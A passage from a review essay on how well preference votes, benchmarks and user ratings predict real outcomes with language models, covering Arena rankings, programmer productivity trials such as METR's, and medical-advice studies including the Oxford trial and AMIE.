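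The weighting can matter a good deal. A model might rate 1,060 among people under 35 and 1,000 among everyone else. If 70% of the voters are under 35, its average is 1,042. If people under 35 make up only 30% of the adult population, weighting by population lowers that average to 1,018.

Despite the differences between age groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear winner in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. The order of the models below it depended on which quality was being judged. xAI's Grok 3 came second for performing the task and eighth for communication style, while Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it interacted and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A single vote for "the better answer" combines all these qualities. Older people also found it harder to say which model had done the task better, declaring a tie 39% of the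 time, compared with 32% for the youngest group.

HUMAINE covers only Britain and the United States, and its participants are people who signed up for paid studies with Prolific, the company that ran it. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some shifts in rank between groups may be noise.

Voters seem to differ even more by language than by age. Moondra and colleagues grouped 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and fitted a separate ranking to each group. Rankings for a single language or language family predicted the votes in that group much better than the overall ranking did. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. A set of five rankings could predict 96% of votes to a standard that the overall ranking met for only 21%.

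Some of these results are less dramatic than they appear. Moondra and colleagues tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, and some groups had barely 50 votes, so a ranking could easily fit noise. Random groups showed smaller differences, which suggests that the effect of language is at least partly real. They also report that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but even a clear 100-point lead would produce that figure. With such a lead, model A would beat model B by about 64 votes to 36, and the 36 votes for B would cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 of every 100 votes would be cancelled.

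In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 battles on a rival platform run by Scale. They found that occupation also affected which models people preferred, beyond the effect of the topic. Lawyers, for example, mostly wanted help with drafting, while scientists and engineers wanted problems solved.

Taken to its limit, this approach produces a ranking for one person. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that shows a user pairs of answers and uses her choices to estimate how much she would like each model and how uncertain that estimate is. It favors models that look promising or whose estimates are still uncertain, and treats a choice about one model as evidence about similar ones. The user can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model", and the search stops when her budget of time or money runs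 out. In experiments that included human participants, the system found suitable models at lower cost than the alternatives. A personal ranking avoids the problem of unrepresentative voters, but the user may still favor a model because she believes its false answers.

### Where votes track correctness

In November 2025 Arena added eight rankings by occupation, including medicine, law and government, mathematics, software, and writing. It also launched an "Expert" ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts. According to its changelog, Arena selects these prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity, though its help page describes them as the work of expert contributors. The ranking's name is a little misleading because this procedure doesn't establish that the voter is an expert. A patient who asks a detailed question about her medication could easily qualify.

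Harder prompts separate models better. Chiang and colleagues had a language model compare GPT-4's answers with Llama-2-70b's on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, 67% on poetry and 53% on recommending films. But a wide gap between two models doesn't establish that voters can tell which answer is right, especially since the judge in this test was a language model rather than a person.

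Voters are best placed to judge websites. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, voters on Arena's web development leaderboard see the finished application from each model, including any errors. They can notice that a button does nothing without reading code, but they won't notice a security hole, and they may prefer an attractive page to a better-built one. Copilot Arena, a related project, moved the comparison into programmers' own editors.

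Votes are a mixed guide to correctness in mathematics. Voters can often check a final number, but CheckMate's participants, who had more training than the average Arena visitor, gave full marks to false proofs. In medicine and law, people usually ask because they don't know the answer, and a mistake may come to light only months later, if ever. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic's Claude was leading Arena's expert rankings for both subjects. This is good evidence that people with medical and legal questions like Claude's answers, but weak evidence that the answers are sound. In creative writing, votes measure taste almost directly, and taste is most of what a reader wants to know about, though the results still depend on whose taste the votes reflect.

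Comparison with static tests suggests that preference and accuracy can diverge widely. Petrova and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but only 13th on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

Arena has begun to collect evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks with tools, also records whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. A download is closer to an outcome measure than a vote is, though people sometimes download bad work. Arena has also revised its "steerability" score. The first version measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. In September Arena changed the score to cover every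 turn it could judge.

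## Programming: opinions compared with working code and measured time

Arena's visitors usually have to judge an answer by reading it, but a programmer can run the code a model gives her and often see within seconds whether it works. Researchers can also run the code and time her work, so programming studies can compare people's opinions of a model with what they achieve using it. The two often differ, and people are especially poor at judging whether a model has saved them time.

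Code can also pass a test and still have faults. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that removes repeated names from a guest list. She tries it on "Ana, Ben, Ana", gets "Ana, Ben" and moves on. The function may still treat "Ana" and "ana" as two guests, or take an hour on a list of a million names, because a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. Researchers often grade with hidden tests so that participants can't write code just to pass them, but even hidden tests don't measure whether a colleague could understand the code next year.

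### RealHumanEval: short tasks against the clock

For *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website with a task description, a code editor and a button that runs the code against tests. The paper's name refers to HumanEval, a static benchmark of short programming problems. Participants got help through either autocomplete or chat. Autocomplete suggested code in grey whenever they paused for two seconds, and they pressed a key to accept it. With chat, they asked questions in a side window and could copy code from the replies. As in CheckMate, the model didn't receive the task unless they typed it in.

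The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. The 17 tasks included solving algorithm puzzles from HumanEval, rearranging tables of data, and editing existing code. Participants could not use a search engine or paste in text from elsewhere. A task counted as complete only when the code passed hidden tests.

A control group of 39 people worked without a model. Everyone else used one of seven models: autocomplete or chat versions of GPT-3.5, Meta's small CodeLlama and its large CodeLlama, or a chat version of GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people at random, except to GPT-4o, which they tested later. The table combines the results for autocomplete and chat.

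| Measure | CodeLlama-7b (small) | CodeLlama-34b (large) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o (chat only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per task, compared with 400 without a model | +10 | −64 | −78 | −60 |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% | – |
| Chat replies with code copied | 29% | 27% | 35% | – |
| Helpfulness (out of 10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that models with better benchmark scores make programmers faster, but not in proportion to the scores. The chat version of the large CodeLlama scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the small one, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the large CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed.

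Diminishing returns are plausible, since the programmer still has to read the task and decide what to ask. But each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the 95% confidence interval for that last comparison runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. The choice of benchmark may also matter. People with a model finished the data tasks 26.3% faster and the editing tasks 17.1% faster than the control group, but took 11.4% longer on the algorithm puzzles. Those puzzles came from HumanEval, so the benchmark seems to consist of the kind of problem where a model helped least.

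The large CodeLlama is also the main evidence that preferences don't match performance. It saved people about a minute per task, while the small version saved nothing, yet participants rated the large one less helpful. They complained that its autocomplete ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models took. But GPT-3.5 beat both CodeLlamas on every row of the table, and the two CodeLlamas did not differ significantly in accepted suggestions or copied replies. The experiment shows that one slow, irritating model can be useful, but it doesn't show that preferences are uninformative in general.

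People's behavior after accepting a suggestion was more informative. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether the accepted code was still in the editor 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the large CodeLlama remained more often than code from the small CodeLlama, which matches the differences in time saved.

### Copilot Arena: votes inside the editor

RealHumanEval's participants worked on assigned tasks in an unfamiliar editor. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from programmers doing their own work. Its free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, shows two models' completions one above the other, in shuffled order. Programmers insert either completion with a keyboard shortcut, which counts as a vote for it, or ignore both by continuing to type. The extension waits until both completions are ready before showing them, so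 the faster model doesn't gain an advantage.

Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Chi and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses and compared the result with other rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with Copilot Arena | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |
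| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| Three static coding benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

Chi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the tasks. Only 40% of the coding prompts on Chatbot Arena contain any code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in existing code, which is a common job in an editor. The kind of task also affected votes within Copilot Arena, where win rates changed substantially in 31% of comparisons between algorithm problems and work on websites and servers, but in only 7% of comparisons between Python and other languages. This explanation is reasonable, but the rankings cover only ten models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even the agreement with Chatbot Arena's coding votes could be due to chance.

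The ranking also depends on the extension's software. Models trained for chat were bad at filling gaps, mostly because they repeated code or got the format wrong. Chi and colleagues changed the prompts to let models repeat some of the surrounding code, which the software then trimmed. On a static test of gap-filling, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 7.4% to 49%. As with HALIE's crosswords, a different prompt could have made the same model perform much worse.

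Copilot Arena's main limitation is that people voted before running the code. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared. A programmer might accept a completion, run it a minute later, find a bug and delete it, and her vote would still count in the model's favor. People voted on only about one in every 390 suggestions served, and they were less likely to vote when completions were slow. Copilot Arena's tasks are more realistic than RealHumanEval's, but its votes record first impressions. Chi and colleagues suggest that later versions could track how long programmers keep the code they accept.

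### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed developers doing real work. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

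Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

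Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into three or writing longer code. The effect of AI is

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast −24%, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and they thought it had taken 80. Outside experts did worse, with economists forecasting −39% and machine learning researchers −38%.

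The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hours those tasks took. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. The recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, which could make the work feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

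The size of the effect is uncertain. Comparing average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this using the developers' forecasts. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, so they may have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required. Still, several other methods of calculation also showed a slowdown.

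Becker and colleagues rightly warn against applying the result to all programming. These developers knew their code very well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the projects had high standards and many unwritten rules. A beginner starting a small project might have saved a lot of time. The gap between believed and measured time savings is probably more widespread, because most people who say that AI saves them time also have no measure of how long the same work would take without it.

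### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they don't trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
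| Returning developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup. But *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged", perhaps because of a misread minus sign.

The real savings were probably larger than these figures. According to METR (2026), more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One, explaining their choice of tasks, compared doing too much by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

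Developers' choices about which tasks to submit to an experiment can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, reducing the total from 100 hours to 60. She is unwilling to do the first five by hand, so she submits only the other five, and the experiment shows no effect.

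The experiment had other problems besides held-back tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, editing files and running programs) ran, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the speedup. Random assignment removes bias only among the tasks and people that enter the experiment, and more enthusiastic AI users are less likely to enter.

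METR considered other designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from picking tasks, but would probably drive away even more of them. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep them. METR also ran a pilot that gave everyone the same task and didn't ask anyone to work without AI. In that pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

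The pilot has an unusually clear outcome measure, because anyone can run the program and time it. But it covers a single task, chosen by the researchers. It also compares two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working alone, the comparison METR's first trial made.

Faster work is not always more valuable. In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a person's team or managers would find valuable). If a developer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, she works ten times faster. But if she would never have spent ten hours on the chart, she has not gained nine hours of useful work.

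### Rating agents during real work

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, the chat window prompted the user for a rating from one to five stars. The study randomly assigned new conversations to versions of the agent that differed in the underlying model, whether users saw a plan, or how soon the agent summarized old messages.

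Only about 5% of conversations received a rating, so Chen and colleagues trained a second model to predict the missing ones. It used 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent's code reached the project's shared repository. Their method, PULSE, estimates average satisfaction for each version as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated conversations − average prediction for rated ones)

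where λ is a weight that the software sets according to how well the predictions match real ratings. Suppose users give the rated conversations 4.0 stars on average. The predictions average 3.9 for those conversations and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.7 − 3.9), or 3.9 stars. The predictions don't have to be accurate, but the rated and unrated conversations must come from the same population. That assumption is doubtful here, since people who left ratings sent noticeably more messages, although the other differences were small.

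Chen and colleagues report that PULSE narrowed confidence intervals by about 40%. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of only 0.29 between its predictions and real ratings, for which the standard formula gives intervals about 4% narrower. The predictions may have fitted the conversations in these comparisons much better, perhaps because the model had trained on some of them. If it had, the intervals are too narrow.

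Users rated the agent about 6% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% higher than with OpenAI's GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven related benchmarks. Showing a plan raised ratings by 3%. Chen and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the benchmark gaps and the rating gaps across seven kinds of task. They give it as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the correlation calculated from their seven published pairs of numbers is about +0.30. With only seven pairs, none of these values differs significantly from zero. The evidence supports the claim that user ratings and benchmark scores favored different models overall, but not that users tend to dislike the qualities that raise benchmark scores.

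Satisfaction also correlated only weakly (0.12) with pushing code to the shared repository. With GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and their sessions had 16% fewer pushes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up. The lower ratings fit that interpretation, but some users may have sent fewer messages because they got what they wanted sooner. None of these measures establishes whether the code was correct.

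According to *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), Agent Arena, Arena's platform for longer tasks, distinguishes a user's confirmation that a task is done from praise or complaints and from the effort the user spent steering the agent.

A capable agent doesn't necessarily help its user. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on developers at a company who tried an agent on real tasks over two days set aside for it. Earlier research had found that a language model could perform key steps of those tasks, but the developers did not benefit from using the agent. They were still learning the tool, though, so two days may have been too short for a fair test.

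### What passing tests leaves out

In METR's first trial, most of the work had to satisfy a project's reviewers, which is a higher standard than passing tests. Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone could often get the core of a task right on some of the same projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code would have passed a hidden test of the core function but still needed a good deal of human work.

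At a company, this work may fall on someone other than the person using the AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A study that measures only the time until the code first works would miss this added review time. The data are observational, so other changes at the firms could explain part of the pattern, though comparing firms before and after adoption reduces that risk.

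Programmers may also understand less of the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and modified rules. Some students had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know that they would later be asked questions about the code.

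Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Some questions asked which of two equivalent snippets was in their code, which tests memory as much as understanding. Others asked what a piece of code was for or what would happen if it changed. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, apparently because their games were already more complete.

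Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent group did worse. This adjustment is risky because the agent affected the first version. A student who built a good game without an agent was probably a stronger programmer than one who built an equally good game with one. The agent group's lower scores on the questions are firmer evidence, since they come from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. However, the other group wrote most of its code by hand, so the scores don't show how an agent compares with an ordinary chatbot that writes whole programs. Students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

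*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured whether code worked, how long it took to write and how well developers understood it. Ten experienced developers used a coding agent on six linked tasks. They could run 136 automated tests at any time but could not read them, and timing for each task ended only when all its required tests had passed. Researchers interviewed the developers after each task and scored their understanding of the code on the first two. Ten people are too few to estimate an average effect, but the procedure can identify a developer who passes every test without being able to explain why the code works.

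## Medical advice: people's decisions compared with the model's knowledge

Medical advice is harder to check than code, which a programmer can run. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually can't check the reply before deciding whether to go to hospital, and a wrong decision can do serious harm. Language models have matched or beaten doctors in several studies that scored the models' own diagnoses. But a large trial that scored people's decisions found that chatbots did not improve them. That trial used models from 2024, and the main studies of newer models have not measured people's decisions.

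### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, aiming for groups that resembled the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about falling ill in everyday life. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The text also describes the student's daily life and medical history, so the participant has to work out which details matter.

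Participants then said which healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. They also had to name every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies). People in these groups had to use the chatbot at least once per scenario and didn't know which model it ran on. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

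Doctors set the correct answers for the scenarios. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. For the headache scenario, the combined list included meningitis, cluster headache and subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain.

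A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if at least one item matched the doctors' list, even if misspelled. The choice of action had to match the doctors' choice exactly, so someone who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance got the same mark as someone who chose to stay at home. Bean and colleagues also analyzed whether people chose too much or too little care.

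### From the model's answer to the participant's

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions. The table compares the models' scores on their own with the results when people were involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
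| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy in identifying conditions fell in two steps of similar size. Given the full text, the model would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 scenarios. In conversation with participants, it named one in about 66. Fewer than 35 in 100 participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer, and some of those may have thought of it themselves. So at least 31 in 100 left out a relevant condition that the model had named.

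The 29 points lost in the first step came largely from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about the pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which would have pointed towards gallstones.

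The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

In the most worrying example, two people given the headache scenario used GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue to a hemorrhage, so some difference between the replies would be reasonable. But the doctors' list also included meningitis, another emergency, and a good reply to the second person would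 at least have asked how the headache began.

In the second step, participants had to choose among the conditions the model mentioned. The model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than random picks from the model's suggestions.

The scoring probably exaggerates this second loss. A list counted as correct if it contained one match, which favored the models because their lists were longer than the participants'. A model would also get credit for mentioning meningitis last, after two harmless explanations. Some of what looks like poor selection by participants may therefore be poor advice from the model about which possibility to take seriously.

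People also had little basis for their choices. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. Another participant withheld some information and used it to test the model's suggestions. A few conversations did recover from errors. In a scenario about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

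Information was lost in a similar way in ChatBench, but the Oxford participants had to name a condition without any answer options, which is closer to what patients have to do.

### The control group

Compared with people using a chatbot, people in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would. The control group was also better at naming "red flag" conditions, which are serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

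Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups in how often people chose the right action. This measure matters more than whether people could name the illness, since a patient can go to the right place without knowing what she has. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and those who were wrong tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

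According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The transcripts support her warning, since following advice to lie down in a dark room with a brain hemorrhage could be fatal. But the trial found that chatbot users chose actions about as well as people who searched the web, though using a chatbot made them worse at explaining their decisions in medical terms.

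GPT-4o's users did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Relying on users' own ratings would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the chatbot helped.

### Exam questions as a predictor

Developers often support claims about medical ability with MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with how its users had done. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their accuracy in choosing the right action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct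 answer.

The exam scores also had almost no correlation with how well people did. This may be partly because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six and subarachnoid hemorrhage ten, so a single question could move a score by 10 to 17 points. That much noise could hide a modest correlation, but it can't explain why the exam scores were nearly always higher than people's results. Simulated patients, another common substitute for human participants, also predicted people's results poorly.

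### Invented illnesses and paid role-players

The Oxford trial may have underestimated how much a chatbot can help, because none of its participants were ill. When a chatbot asks whether pressing on the stomach hurts, a real patient can press and find out, while a participant can only look for the answer in the scenario. A real patient also has more reason to ask another question when a reply is unclear.

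Other parts of the design made the task easier than real life. Doctors had already put the symptoms into plain language, and no participant was frightened or in pain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the ready-made cases in most tests. The Oxford participants started from a ready-made case and still left out important details. Patients who have to notice and describe their symptoms themselves may leave out more.

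Participants earned only £2.25, so some may have been careless. But the control group earned the same amount and was better at identifying medical conditions. Carelessness could explain that difference only if it lowered chatbot users' performance more, perhaps because they accepted the first reply while people using a search engine had to read at least one page.

The ten scenarios are a more serious limit on what the trial can show. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones. A chatbot may be more useful for an illness the person has never heard of than for a cold, whose symptoms are easy to search for.

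### AMIE and the trained actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favorable result from a different design. The researchers built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google model trained for medical conversations, partly on simulated consultations. They tested it in the style of a medical school exam in which trained actors play patients from a script.

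The study used 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each, an actor had a text conversation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each submitted a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Three specialists judged the lists and the conversations.

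AMIE's lists of possible conditions were more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first condition or the first ten. The specialists also rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including several related to empathy. Tu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these ratings, which is that the doctors weren't used to consulting by live text chat and AMIE wrote much longer replies, which can seem more careful.

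Tu and colleagues also tested whether AMIE asked better questions than the doctors or interpreted the answers better. They had AMIE write new diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. Its accuracy, as scored by software, was about the same as with its own conversations. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the doctors at collecting information and better at interpreting it.

AMIE's success is consistent with the Oxford result because the AMIE study scored the model's answers, while the Oxford trial scored the participants' answers. In the case of the student with the headache, AMIE might ask whether the pain came on suddenly, and an actor who knows the script would say yes. AMIE would put a hemorrhage on its list, and the specialists would mark the list correct. No one would record whether the actor had understood the danger or would have gone to hospital. In the Oxford trial,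 the participant has to realize that the sudden onset is worth mentioning, pick the hemorrhage from the model's suggestions, and choose the right service to score on both questions.

AMIE's design thus removes most of the first loss, because the model leads the interview and the actor knows the part. The design can't detect the second loss. The comparison groups also differ, since AMIE was compared with doctors restricted to text chat and the Oxford chatbots were compared with members of the public using a search engine. A model could outperform those doctors and still be no more useful to people at home than the National Health Service website.

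### AMIE with real patients

A later study used real patients instead of actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults talk to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation over a video link and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but doctors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

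Eight weeks later, other doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. It was among the first three items for 75% and at the top for 56%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and better value for money.

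The 90% figure may be slightly too high because the final diagnoses used to score AMIE were not fully independent of it. The clinic's staff received AMIE's conversation, including its list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis relied on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases, though they may also have been easier. However, more than a quarter of the staff who answered a survey had not had time to look at AMIE's notes.

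The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone who could only take part by phone. Every patient already had an appointment, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE helps people decide if they need one. It had no control group, so it tested whether the system can work safely under supervision, not whether patients benefit from it. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a nationwide randomized study with the healthcare provider Included Health as ongoing.

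### Letting the model ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, a model could ask for them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 people who described real symptoms through the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version's only instruction was to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose itself.

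About 1,200 participants later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. Each of the four interviewing versions was more accurate than the basic one, by 28% on average. The two that used standard questions had a combined accuracy of 78%, and the two that chose their own had 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for more information seems to have mattered more than how the chatbot chose its questions.

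Because the underlying model was the same and assignment was random, this is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the first loss by leading the conversation. With GPT-4o, however, at least half of the drop in the Oxford trial came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition, so Breda and colleagues go too far when they attribute the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. SymptomAI scores the chatbot's list, not the user's decision, so it provides no evidence that better questions would reduce the second loss, which occurs after the model mentions a relevant condition.

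The study also compared SymptomAI with doctors. In 517 cases, three doctors read the same conversation. Two of them wrote their own lists of diagnoses, and the third ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list came first 53% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. In *SymptomAI*, a shorter account of the research, Breda and Sunshine (2026) point out that the doctors couldn't ask their own questions and might have sought different information. They also note that some participants had years of experience with a chronic illness. These participants may have described their symptoms in terms that made the diagnosis easy.

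### Doctors and students as users

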